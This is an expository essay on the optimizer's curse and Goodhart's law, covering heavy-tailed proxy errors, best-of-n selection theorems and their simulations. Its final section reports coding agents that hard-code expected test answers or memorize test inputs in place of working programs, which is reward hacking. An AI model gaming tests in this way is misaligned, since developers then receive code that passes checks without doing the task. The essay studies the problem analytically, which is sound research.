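Disappointment is the gap between the winner's score and its true value. A choice does harm only if the winner's true value is lower than what the chooser would have had otherwise, for example by picking at random or doing nothing. In Smith and Winkler's case of equally good options, the best of a hundred scores 2.51 standard deviations above its true value on average, but choosing it does no harm because every option is worth the same. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate and the optimizer's decisions need not be bad.

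An inflated score does cause harm when somebody acts on the number itself. The winner of an oil auction pays a price based on its inflated estimate. The firm's highest-scoring applicant out of 100 would, on average, score about 85 and perform at about 72.5. If the firm took the 85 at face value and replaced an employee who reliably performs at 75 with this applicant, it would be worse off. The ranking of the applicants would still be sound, but the firm would have compared a score inflated by selection with the employee's uninflated 75.

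If errors are independent of true values, picking the top scorer is at least as good on average as picking at random. This is because, for a given error, raising a candidate's true value raises its score by the same amount, so its chance of winning either stays the same or goes up. The result holds whatever the shape of the error's tail, though heavy-tailed errors can make the advantage very small. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets the same result as an exercise for a closely related kind of selection.

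The argument fails if the errors depend on the true value, because raising the value might then also change the error. Thomas and Kwa's next exercise is to find an example in which the scores are unbiased at every true value but selection still does worse than a random pick. Smith and Winkler's theorem applies both to that example and to the harmless case of equal options, so a chooser who knows only that the expected disappointment is above zero cannot tell which case they are in.

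## When a high score comes from one large error

When true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, true value makes up the same expected share of a high score, no matter how high the score is. If the errors are heavy-tailed, that share can shrink towards zero as the score rises. The top-scoring candidate can then have an enormous error and an ordinary true value, and in a large enough search it almost always does.

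### One big jump or two moderate ones

The definition of a subexponential distribution implies that a very large sum of independent draws from it is almost always due to one draw. This is called the single-big-jump principle. If the draws are non-negative and their sum exceeds x, the probability that one of them alone exceeds x approaches 1 as x rises.

A proxy score is the sum of two quantities that usually have different distributions. The important property of each distribution is how quickly its tail falls. A standard normal draw that exceeds 4 has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5. The chance is 55% for a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tail function falls like x^(−3).

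*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the consequence geometrically. Each candidate is a point, with its error X on one axis and its true value V on the other. The candidates with a score of t lie on the line V + X = t, and the question is where on that line most of them are. If both quantities have densities proportional to exp(−|x|^c), up to a change of scale, the contours of equal probability satisfy |v|^c + |x|^c = constant, and their shape depends on c.

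For normal distributions c is 2, and the contours are circles if the variances are equal. The smallest circle that reaches the slanted line touches it at its midpoint, where value and error each contribute t/2. For a score of 6 from two standard normal parts, an even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as a split of 6 and 0.

If c is one half, both tails are heavy and the contours are four-pointed stars with sides that curve inwards. The points of the star touch the line first, so the most likely candidates with a high score get nearly all of it from one source. For a score of 100, a split of 50 and 50 is about 1/63 as likely as one of 100 and 0. Thomas and Kwa note that the score is then almost entirely error or almost entirely value, with equal probability. But if value is only half as large as error at the same rarity, high scores are nearly always due to error, and selection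 produces no extra value in the limit.

The contours change from convex to concave at c = 1, the exponential case. At that value they are diamonds with straight sides, and every split of the score into two positive parts is equally likely.

### Normal value with Student-t error

Suppose true values are standard normal and errors, independent of them, follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The table shows how far true values and errors each reach, and the expected true value of the candidate with the highest sum of the two among n candidates. In the last column, the errors are instead normal with the same variance of 3.

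| n | 1-in-n level of value | 1-in-n level of error | Winner's expected value | Same, with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 4.54 | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 10.2 | 0.35 | 1.62 |
| 1 million | 4.75 | about 103 | 0.035 | 2.43 |

Candidates have an average true value of 0. With ten candidates, heavy-tailed errors reduce the winner's expected true value slightly less than normal errors do, because most of them are smaller. Under heavy-tailed errors, that expected value peaks at about 0.88 with around 20 candidates, then falls. With a million candidates, the winner scores around 100, and a candidate with a true value of 4.75 and no error would rank behind roughly 11,000 others.

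A candidate whose true value is 5 needs an error above 5 to score above 10, while a candidate whose true value is 0 needs an error above 10. With Student-t errors, the better candidate is about 7 times as likely to score above 10, but only 17% more likely to score above 100 and 1.5% more likely to score above 1,000. A very high threshold therefore hardly distinguishes good candidates from average ones when errors follow this distribution. With standard normal errors, the better candidate is already about 4 × 10^16 times as likely to score above 10, and this ratio grows as the threshold rises.

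This bears on the bounded-search objection in two ways. First, a search can pass its best size long before it is exhaustive. With 100,000 candidates, the expected value here is about 0.07, so more than 90% of the gain at n = 20 is lost. Second, the winner is still slightly better on average than a random candidate, so the larger search has wasted effort without finding anything unusually harmful.

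### When selection gains nothing in the limit

Kwa and colleagues generalize the example to a theorem, using a simpler kind of selection than best-of-n. They take a random candidate from those that score at least t and let t rise. The result also applies to best-of-n, because once we know the runner-up's score, the winner is a random candidate that scores above it. If scores have no ceiling, the runner-up's score rises without limit as n grows.

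Their Theorem 5 has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

The conclusion is that

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

The proof also assumes that V has a probability density, although Kwa and colleagues suspect that this assumption is unnecessary. Normally distributed values with Student-t errors meet every condition.

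The fourth condition requires the tail of V to be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. A smaller difference isn't enough, because a rare candidate with an enormous true value can still affect the average. For example, let V be Pareto with index 3 and X be Pareto with index 2, both with minimum 1. At a high threshold t, only about one winner in t passes because of a high true value, but the true value of such a winner averages 1.5t. These winners therefore add about 1.5 to the expected true value, however high the threshold is. As t grows, the expected true value approaches 3, twice the average of 1.5 for a random candidate.

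The proof compares candidates by their chance of clearing the threshold. Define

Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t)

This is how many times as likely a candidate with true value v is to clear the threshold as a candidate with true value 0. If f is the density of V, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) Q(v) dv / ∫ f(v) Q(v) dv

If Q(v) were 1 for every v, the right-hand side would equal E[V]. The proof has to show that Q(v)'s departure from 1 has a vanishing effect as t rises. Subexponential tails are flat enough for this, because some function h(t) rises to infinity so slowly that P(X > t − h(t)) / P(X > t) still approaches 1. The proof uses h(t) to split the true values into four regions.

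| True value v | Why the region has little effect on the average for large t |
|---|---|
| Below −h(t) | Such low values are rare, and clearing the threshold makes them rarer still. |
| Between −h(t) and h(t) | Q(v) is close to 1 throughout, so V keeps its original distribution here. |
| Between h(t) and t − h(t) | Value and error would both have to be fairly large. By the single-big-jump principle this is so rare that even values close to t contribute almost nothing. |
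| Above t − h(t) | Value reaches the threshold almost unaided. The fourth condition makes this rare enough to outweigh its size. |

The numerator therefore approaches E[V]. A similar split shows that the denominator approaches 1.

### What "catastrophic" means here

Kwa and colleagues call this return to the expected value of a random candidate "catastrophic Goodhart". It is the worst possible result when the error is independent of true value, because selecting for a high score then can't lower expected value below that of a random pick.

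The second row of the table implies that, in the limit, the winner's true value has the same distribution as a random candidate's, which is a stronger result than the theorem's conclusion about averages. If one candidate in a hundred would cause damage, about one winner in a hundred will too.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that ending where you started isn't very bad and that an AI developer might take the theorem as proof that optimization does no harm. One of the two authors replied that the name was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network learning a new task loses everything it had learned about an old one, though it does no worse than chance on the old task.

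The reply also questioned whether the starting point is safe. If alignment training adds nothing to true value, the model is no better aligned than the one the developer started with. The reply suggested that, for a very capable system, even a random draw from the base distribution might be a disaster. Whether it would be depends entirely on what the base distribution contains, which the theorem does not cover.

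### Light-tailed errors

Theorem 6 gives conditions for the opposite result. V and X are again independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the tail of X satisfies

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] rises without limit as t increases. This holds for any shape of V's tail, as long as V has no upper bound.

The proof fixes an arbitrary level c and compares candidates worth less than c with candidates worth more than c + 1. To clear the same threshold, the worse group needs errors at least one point larger. Under the condition on X, one extra point of error becomes arbitrarily unlikely as t rises, so the worse group's share of the selected candidates goes to zero. The expected value therefore eventually exceeds any c.

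Normal errors satisfy the condition. Exponential errors are light-tailed but don't satisfy it. For an exponential with mean 1, the ratio is e^(−1), about 0.37, at every t. Exponential errors aren't subexponential either, so neither theorem applies to them.

The exponential case is easy to work out directly. If V is standard normal and X is exponential with mean 1, the density of V among candidates with score t is proportional to

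e^(−v²/2) · e^(−(t − v)), for v ≤ t

As a function of v, this is a normal density with mean 1, cut off at t, so the expected true value approaches 1 as the score rises. Adding more candidates eventually stops helping, but it doesn't undo the earlier gain. Light-tailed errors therefore don't guarantee that selection will keep improving the true value, because they can lead to either unlimited improvement or a plateau.

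### Three outcomes when true value has a ceiling

Many true values are bounded. An answer to a mathematics problem, for example, is either correct or incorrect, so its true value has a maximum that more search can't exceed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) classifies what happens to best-of-n when true value is bounded and errors are independent of it.

Let p(x) be the density of the error and define its log-slope

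ψ(x) = −(d/dx) log p(x)

At a high score, crediting a candidate with one more point of true value means it needs one point less of error, which makes the score about e^ψ times as likely. Suppose ψ(x) approaches a limit λ as x grows. Then the expected true value at very high scores approaches

m(λ) = E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

This is the average of V after reweighting every candidate by e^(λV). The theorem also requires that the density be positive and have a sufficiently smooth logarithm, and that true values close to the ceiling occur with positive probability.

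For normal errors, ψ(x) grows in proportion to x, so λ is infinite and the expected value approaches the best possible value. For Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, ψ(x) is constant for positive x and the expected value levels off between the average and the best. For Student-t, Pareto and lognormal errors, ψ(x) falls to zero and the expected value returns to the average.

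Suppose half of all answers are correct, with V = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The probability that an answer with a given score is correct is then:

| Error | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 92% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% |

A score of 100 is strong evidence of a correct answer in the top row but almost none in the bottom row. At scores up to 3, a chooser would have little reason to suspect that the Laplace and Student-t cases differ.

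Gui and colleagues also identify exactly which errors can make a higher score indicate a lower expected value. If the logarithm of the error's density never curves upwards, as with normal and Laplace errors, the winner's expected value never falls as n grows. If the logarithm curves upwards anywhere, then for at least one two-valued V, the expected value falls as the score rises over some range.

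### How soon the downturn arrives

These limits don't describe a search of a few hundred candidates, so Gui and colleagues also ran simulations. True values were spread evenly between −√3 and √3, giving a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They combined eight error distributions with six correlations between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95, and drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each combination. They recorded a downturn only if the fall from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

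Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom produced downturns at all six correlations, while normal and Laplace errors produced none. Student-t errors with 10 degrees of freedom were borderline, and those with 30 showed only improvement.

A better proxy delayed the downturn and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the best n was 12, and expected value had dropped by 0.495 by n = 512. At a correlation of 0.95, the best n was 32 and the drop was 0.296. Raising the degrees of freedom to 6 at the same correlation moved the best n to 128 and reduced the drop to 0.018.

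The case with 30 degrees of freedom has the same limit as the others but approaches it much more slowly. With ν degrees of freedom, the winner's advantage over a random candidate eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30. To shrink the factor as much with ν = 30, a search would need about 3 × 10^32 candidates.

The peak comes sooner than that. When errors are wide compared with the range of true values, Gui and colleagues estimate the best n as 1/P(T > √ν), where T is a Student-t draw with ν degrees of freedom. This gives 11 for 3 degrees of freedom, about 200 for 10, and about 330,000 for 30. The estimate for 10 fits the borderline result in a simulation that stopped at 512. A developer could therefore see steady improvement up to thousands of candidates under an error distribution that eventually cancels the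 whole gain.

Even a small fraction of heavy-tailed errors leads to the same limit, though the effect may appear only in a very large search. If one error in 10,000 comes from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest are normal, a search of 100 candidates includes a heavy-tailed error only about 1% of the time. Such errors therefore change the expected true value of the selected candidate by at most 1% of the range of true values.

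Gui and colleagues found downturns in 24 of 54 settings with bounded true values and in 17 of 54 with standard normal values, which their theorem doesn't cover. Both totals include six settings in which the error depends on the true value. Theorem 5 still guarantees an eventual return to the average for normal values with independent Student-t errors. But normal values have no upper limit, so it takes more search before errors dominate the highest scores.

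### When true value has a heavy tail too

Some true values vary enormously, such as the returns on start-ups, where a few companies earn most of an investor's returns. Thomas and Kwa point out that if V has a heavier tail than X, Theorem 5 applies with V and X exchanged. The expected error of the selected candidates then returns to its ordinary average, and nearly all of a very high score is true value. With a Pareto value of index 2 and a Pareto error of index 3, one candidate in a million has a value above 1,000, while one in a million has an error above 100, so selection works well despite the heavy-tailed errors.

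If values and errors have power-law tails with the same exponent, large values and large errors both produce winners. Suppose V is Pareto with index 2 and the errors have the same distribution but are twice as large. Errors then exceed a high level four times as often as values do, so about one winner in five scores high because of its true value, however high the scores go. The winner's expected true value keeps rising in proportion to its score.

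When the error's tail is only a little heavier than the value's, the typical result and the average can move in opposite directions. Let the value V be Pareto with index 2.5 and the error X be Pareto with index 2. At scores around 10,000, which a search of 100 million candidates typically reaches, about 99% of winners are ordinary candidates with huge errors. The other 1% have values above 10,000, which raises the average value of a winner to about 167, compared with 1.7 for a random candidate. A single search will therefore almost certainly return an ordinary candidate, even though the average over many searches is high.

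Kwa and colleagues simulated some of these contests with up to 65,536 candidates and 100 searches per setting. Values were normal or Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2, and most of the errors had a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, the winner's value kept rising as the number of candidates grew. In five of the six settings with lognormal or Student-t errors (3 or 5 degrees of freedom), it rose and then started to fall at around 100 or 1,000 candidates. In the sixth, which had Student-t errors with 5 degrees of freedom and Student-t values with 10, it started to fall only near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose heavy tail gives it infinite variance, the winner was never clearly better than a random candidate.

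One of the five downturns occurs with Student-t values and lognormal errors, even though the values have the heavier tail. A lognormal tail eventually falls below every power law, so true value dominates high scores in the limit. But if the errors are a standard lognormal rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the recovery takes more than 10^40 candidates. From a little over 100 candidates up to any feasible number, the lognormal errors reach further than the values do. The outcome of a real search therefore depends on how the two tails compare near the 1-in-n level.

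Thomas and Kwa apply this to having an AI system write alignment research proposals and selecting the ones that people rate most highly. They don't know whether the true quality of such proposals is heavy-tailed, so they recommend making sure the rating errors are light-tailed. This is the cautious choice if the errors are independent of true quality, because a sufficiently light error tail works with any distribution of true quality.

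## When the size of the error depends on the true value

The previous section's conclusion that light-tailed errors are safe also requires the errors to be independent of true value. A real scorer may judge bad candidates less consistently than good ones. For example, an examiner gives most correct solutions about the same mark, but might give a confident wrong one anything from zero to nearly full marks. If bad candidates have larger errors, they get the highest scores in a big enough search, even when every error is normally distributed.

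### Two groups competing for the top score

In the simplest case, every candidate is either a correct or an incorrect answer, as in the work of Yano and colleagues, and scores are normally distributed within each group. Correct answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones have μ_w and σ_w. If a fraction p of all answers is correct, n draws contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest among the incorrect ones.

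With one candidate, the chance of success is p. With two, the search succeeds if both are correct, or if exactly one is correct and it has the higher score. Let q be the probability that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. The second candidate then changes the chance of success by

p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

This is positive when q is above one half, which for normal scores means that correct answers have the higher mean.

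In large searches the spread matters more than the mean. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), and only the second term grows with n. The group with the larger σ therefore wins eventually, whatever the means are. (If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins.) This gives four phases, where accuracy is the probability that the selected answer is correct:

| | Correct answers have the higher mean | Incorrect answers have the higher mean |
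|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the wider spread | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers have the wider spread | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0% | Accuracy falls towards 0% |

Yano and colleagues call the bottom-left phase reward hacking. For other distributions, q still determines whether the second candidate helps, and the upper tails determine what happens in the limit. A heavy tail in the scores is harmless here if it comes from the correct answers.

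### How soon accuracy falls

In the reward-hacking phase, the two groups' top scores draw level when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives the crossover formula quoted earlier:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This approximation is only leading-order, and it ignores the shares of correct and incorrect answers. The table compares it with exact calculations for equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The middle row is the earlier example, and the other rows change only the spread of the incorrect answers' scores.

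| Gap in standard deviations | n* | Answers of each kind when the 1-in-n levels meet | n with the highest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 44 | 5 | 65% | under 1% |
| 0.25 | 3,000 | 31,600 | about 30 | 74% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 270,000 | 3.5 million | about 100 | 78% | 57% |

Accuracy can peak long before n*. It starts to fall soon after a higher score stops being evidence that an answer is correct, which happens at the score s where

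(s − μ_c)/σ_c² = (s − μ_w)/σ_w²

In the middle row s is 2.78, and about one answer in 39 scores higher. Accuracy falls to 63% by n = 3,000, and by the time the top scores are equal, selection does no better than a random pick. Yano and colleagues report that n* matched the best n in their simulations. It nearly does in the top row, but the other rows show that the two don't always match.

This is a problem for the bounded-search objection, because none of these scores has a heavy tail and the best search is never large. In the top row, a search of 100 candidates has an accuracy of 45%, which is already worse than a random pick.

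Comparing answers in pairs would hardly distinguish the three rows, since a correct answer outscores an incorrect one 71%, 73% and 74% of the time. Small errors in measuring the spreads can also change n* greatly. Narrowing the gap from 0.25 to 0.2 multiplies it by 90.

Yano and colleagues use n* in a stopping rule that needs no answer key. As answers arrive, a program fits two normal distributions to their scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution is wider, the program stops sampling once n reaches the estimated n*, but never before 32 answers. In the middle row, even perfect estimates would let the search run to about 100 times its best size. The rule can also stop too early if correct answers have the lower mean and the wider spread, since accuracy then falls before it recovers.

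### Scale beats shift

Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for true values that can lie anywhere in a bounded range. They assume the error of a candidate with true value v is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). If σ(v) varies continuously and is largest at a single true value, the expected true value of the winner approaches that value as n grows, which they call "scale beats shift". If the noisiest candidates are worse than average, a large enough search does worse on average than a random pick.

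The reason is visible in the log-likelihood of a score t for a candidate with true value v. Apart from a constant, it is

−t²/(2σ(v)²) + tv/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v)

At high scores the t² term dominates, and it depends on v only through σ(v). A larger σ(v) makes this term less negative, so the noisiest candidates become the most likely source of the score. If σ is the same for every candidate, so is the t² term, and the next term, tv/σ², is largest for the highest true value. This is why selection works when normal errors are independent of true value.

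Suppose good candidates are worth 1 and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while equally common bad candidates are worth −1 and have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. A candidate who scores 3 is about 7 times as likely to be good as bad. One who scores 6 is about 3 times as likely to be bad as good, and one who scores 10 is more than 500,000 times as likely to be bad.

Gui and colleagues give the example of an error proportional to the true value. If the worst possible loss is larger than the best possible gain, a large enough search selects the worst candidates. How large it has to be depends on the size of the errors. Suppose a firm is choosing between projects that would gain 5 and projects that would lose 10. If the standard deviation of the error is half the size of the gain or loss, one project in a billion of either kind scores above 20. Losing projects get the top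 scores only in searches larger than that, which no firm will conduct. If the standard deviation equals the whole gain or loss, one project in 740 of either kind scores above 20, so losing projects can get the top scores when a firm has only a few thousand proposals.

The simulations again spread true values evenly between −√3 and √3 and searched up to 512 candidates. The errors were normally distributed, with a standard deviation 7.4 times as large at one end of the range as at the other. When the best candidates had the largest errors, the winner's expected value was highest at 512 candidates for all six correlations between score and value. When the worst candidates had the largest errors, the winner's expected value peaked earlier and then fell for four of the six correlations. The largest fall was 1.94, more than half the range, and left the winner worse on average than a random candidate.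 In one of the settings where the expected value fell, the score had a rank accuracy of 0.828, so a test of how well it ordered typical candidates would have looked reassuring.

### Unbiased scores that still mislead

Light tails are not enough, even if the scores are also unbiased at every true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. True values are standard normal. Candidates with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other candidates have no error.

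A candidate outside the noisy band scores above 5 only if its true value is above 5, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. Overall, about 1 candidate in 186 scores above 5, and all but about 1 in 19,000 of these come from the band. Candidates scoring above 5 have an average true value of only 0.36. If the scores had no errors, the top 1 in 186 would average about 2.9.

Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value approaches 0 as the threshold rises. This appears to be a slip, because the limit is 1. Every candidate inside the band has the same error distribution, so those with higher true values are more likely to pass the threshold, and the candidates that pass concentrate near the band's upper edge. The example still shows that Theorem 6 depends on independence. When light-tailed errors are independent of true value, the expected true value grows without limit, but here it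 approaches only 1, even though candidates with much higher true values exist and have perfectly accurate scores.

The result is worse if the noisy band moves so that errors affect only candidates with true values between −2 and −1. About 1 candidate in 1,800 then scores above 4, and the average true value in that group is −0.97, compared with 0 for a random candidate. This example also answers Thomas and Kwa's exercise about unbiased scores, mentioned earlier.

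In these examples the chooser cannot tell which scores are noisy. If the chooser could, the shrinkage described in the section on the optimizer's curse would solve the problem, because it would discount a high score from the noisy band and leave the accurate scores unchanged.

### Familiar and unfamiliar candidates

Some critics of the independence assumption think that modelling the error as random noise, even with a variable spread, misses the main reason proxies fail. They argue that people adopt a proxy because it works on familiar cases, and that it fails on other kinds of case. Smiles, the measure in Hibbard's proposal, are a good sign of happiness in ordinary life but not in a world with far more artificial faces than human ones. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but misjudge one written with superhuman skill at manipulation.

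This kind of failure can happen without a heavy tail. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is unfamiliar and always scores 8 but is always worth −5. The rest have standard normal true values and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The winner's expected value is 2.2 with 100 candidates and 2.1 with 1,000, but −1.9 with 10,000 and −5 with a million. It drops as the number of candidates, n, approaches 1/p, where p is the share of unfamiliar candidates. The bounded-search objection therefore depends on p and n again, as in the first section. Measuring the errors of familiar candidates doesn't reveal p, however precise the measurements are.

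The argument for independence as a rough model is that a proposal's value and its error often come from different features. Solving a technical problem makes a proposal better, while impressive vocabulary and an optimistic tone only raise its rating. A trick that gets the rater to type an enormous number might have little effect on quality in either direction. Independence is plausible if the features that produce error take no space or effort away from the solution. It is less plausible if they do, because a ten-page proposal that spends eight pages on persuasion has only two left for the solution. In that case, a large error would be a sign of low quality among proposals with very high ratings.

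Kwa and colleagues expect that errors in practice depend on the true value. They offer this as one possible explanation for an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which too much optimization of small reward models lowered the true score. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, and light-tailed errors should not cause such a decline if they are independent of the true value. The decline could still happen if outputs with large errors also tend to have features that make them bad. Alternatively, a better search might find heavy tails in the models they examined, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavier-tailed errors than those models do.

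The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. In the two-group model, dependence is enough to produce a decline, because bad answers have a wider spread of scores, even though the scores are purely normal. Yano and colleagues often find this wider spread in real reward-model scores, but that doesn't show what happened in the earlier experiment. Kwa and colleagues propose looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people want, so that a large error would at least not indicate a bad output.

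### When bad candidates cannot score high

Error that depends on the true value can also help the chooser. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. If it works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof, however persuasive the proof looks to a human reader. The first section's formula for exploits, 1 − (1 − p)^n, then gives the chance of finding at least one valid proof in n attempts, where p is the fraction of a system's attempts that are valid. With p at 1%, this chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 500. Each doubling of n squares the probability of finding no valid proof.

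Noisy scores give much slower progress, even in the favourable phases. Suppose correct and incorrect answers have normally distributed scores with the same mean, and the correct ones have 1.25 times the spread. Yano and colleagues' calculation for normal scores then gives a failure rate that falls roughly in proportion to n^(−0.56). Once n is large, a tenfold increase cuts the failure rate to a little over a quarter of its previous level.

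Formal proofs are safe to search because the proof assistant rejects everything it can't verify, so a bad candidate has no chance of a lucky high score. Scoring good candidates accurately would not be enough, because in Kwa and colleagues' counterexample the best candidates have perfectly accurate scores and still lose to mediocre candidates with large errors. A reviewer of business plans or research proposals could copy the proof assistant by giving a low score to any plan whose claims are impossible to check.

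Such a reviewer would reject some good plans, but this does less harm than accepting bad ones. A checker that wrongly rejects half of all valid proofs only halves p, so the search needs about twice as many attempts. The method also depends on the formal statement of the theorem. If the statement leaves out a condition that its author cared about, a proof can pass every check and still be useless. When such proofs are much easier to find than useful ones, the search will probably return one.

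## Scores with a ceiling, where many candidates tie at the top

Many scores have a maximum that candidates can reach exactly. A proof assistant gives the same verdict to every proof it accepts, a program can pass all its tests, a rater can give five stars out of five, and a developer can clip a reward model's output so that anything above 10 counts as 10. In a large enough search, several candidates share the highest score, and the choice between them has to depend on something other than the score.

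Let q be the probability that a single draw reaches the ceiling. The chance that a search of n candidates finds at least one top scorer is about 63% when n = 1/q and above 99.9% when n = 7/q. Once the search has found one, more candidates can't raise the best score and only add to the ties, which number about nq. If one program in 100 passes its tests, a search of 10,000 programs finds about 100 that pass, and the developer can't use the test results to choose among them.

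### The share of exploits among top scorers

Some top scorers are honest, meaning that they really solve the task, and the rest are exploits. Let p_honest and p_exploit be the probabilities that a single draw is a top scorer of each kind, so that q is their sum. A draw that has reached the ceiling is then an exploit with probability p_exploit / q. Because the draws are independent, this holds for each top scorer separately, whether there are two of them or two thousand. If the chooser breaks ties at random, then

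P(the winner is an exploit) = p_exploit / (p_exploit + p_honest)

whenever the search has found a top scorer at all. The size of the search doesn't appear in the formula. The result is the same if the chooser samples until something passes and keeps that candidate.

Suppose exploits occur once in 10,000 draws. About 9% of top scorers are then exploits if honest solutions occur once in 1,000 draws, rising to 99% if they occur once in a million. The table shows how often searches of different sizes return each kind of top scorer.

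| Task | n | Exploit | Honest solution | No top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (honest 1 in 1,000) | 100 | 0.9% | 9.5% | 89.6% |
| | 10,000 | 9.1% | 90.9% | almost 0 |
| | 1 million | 9.1% | 90.9% | almost 0 |
| Harder (honest 1 in a million) | 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| | 10,000 | 63% | 0.6% | 36% |
| | 1 million | 99% | 1% | almost 0 |

Hard tasks are therefore more dangerous, even though exploits are no more common there. A search of 100 candidates seldom returns an exploit on the harder task, as the bounded-search objection holds, but it almost never returns any other passing program either. A developer who needs one will be tempted to keep sampling, so a small search protects against exploits here only if the developer is willing to accept that it failed.

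Honest solutions can be rare in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found many problems that the model solved, but only rarely.

### Coding models that pass tests without solving the task

Programming is the best-studied case, because developers often accept code when it passes a set of tests. A program with an ordinary bug that the tests miss counts as an exploit, even without any trickery, because it has a high score and a low true value.

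*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model at the time, on short Python problems. The model's programs were correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. The standard tests accepted every correct program and rejected 75% of the incorrect ones. With these figures, the formula gives an error rate among passing programs of about 3.6% on easy problems and 63% on hard ones.

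For a mixture of easy and hard problems, the share of passing programs that are wrong rises with more sampling. Easy problems made up 58% of the set, so about 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. With unlimited attempts, the share rises to 28%, because the easy problems are soon solved and later passes come mostly from hard ones. From the third attempt onwards, a newly passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. When Stroebl and colleagues resampled real programs and treated the harm from a wrong one as four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted.

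The formula treats p_exploit as fixed, but a coding agent may cheat more when honest work fails. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems with tests they could read and edit. On 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex produced legitimate, correct solutions 77.2% of the time and hard-coded the expected answers 0.7% of the time. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, it produced legitimate, correct solutions 22.2% of the time and hard-coded answers 44.4% of the time.

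If the exploit rate had stayed at 0.7%, exploits would have made up about 3% of these two kinds of solution on the ambiguous problems. Instead they made up two thirds, or four of six. The exact ratio means little with so few solutions, but it suggests that exploits can make up a larger share of solutions on hard tasks than a fixed exploit rate implies. Gabor and colleagues also found that successive Anthropic reasoning models cheated less on their fixed set of problems, but they couldn't rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks.

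In the limiting case, p_honest is zero and every winner is an exploit. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) constructs such tasks by adding one test that contradicts the specification. For example, an agent has to write a palindrome checker that ignores case and punctuation, but one test passes only if the checker rejects "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". In similar tasks from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an honest agent either fails the faulty test or writes ABORT and reports it. A search that kept only passing submissions would discard all the honest ones.

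The most extensive measurement, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), sets 30 tasks with much larger programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. In the database task, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires everything the hidden tests check, and a reference program passes them all.

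Nearly every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, so those scores could hardly distinguish good programs from bad ones, but the hidden tests could. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a working compiler.

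More search did not reliably close the gap. With Anthropic's Claude Code, three search strategies all came close to the top visible score but left gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. This result resembles the formula's prediction but doesn't test it directly, because the agents revised their programs after seeing test results and so did not draw candidates independently. Zhao and colleagues also count the whole gap as reward hacking, although some of it probably comes from honest failures to make the parts of a large program work together. Both causes mislead a developer who relies on the visible tests.

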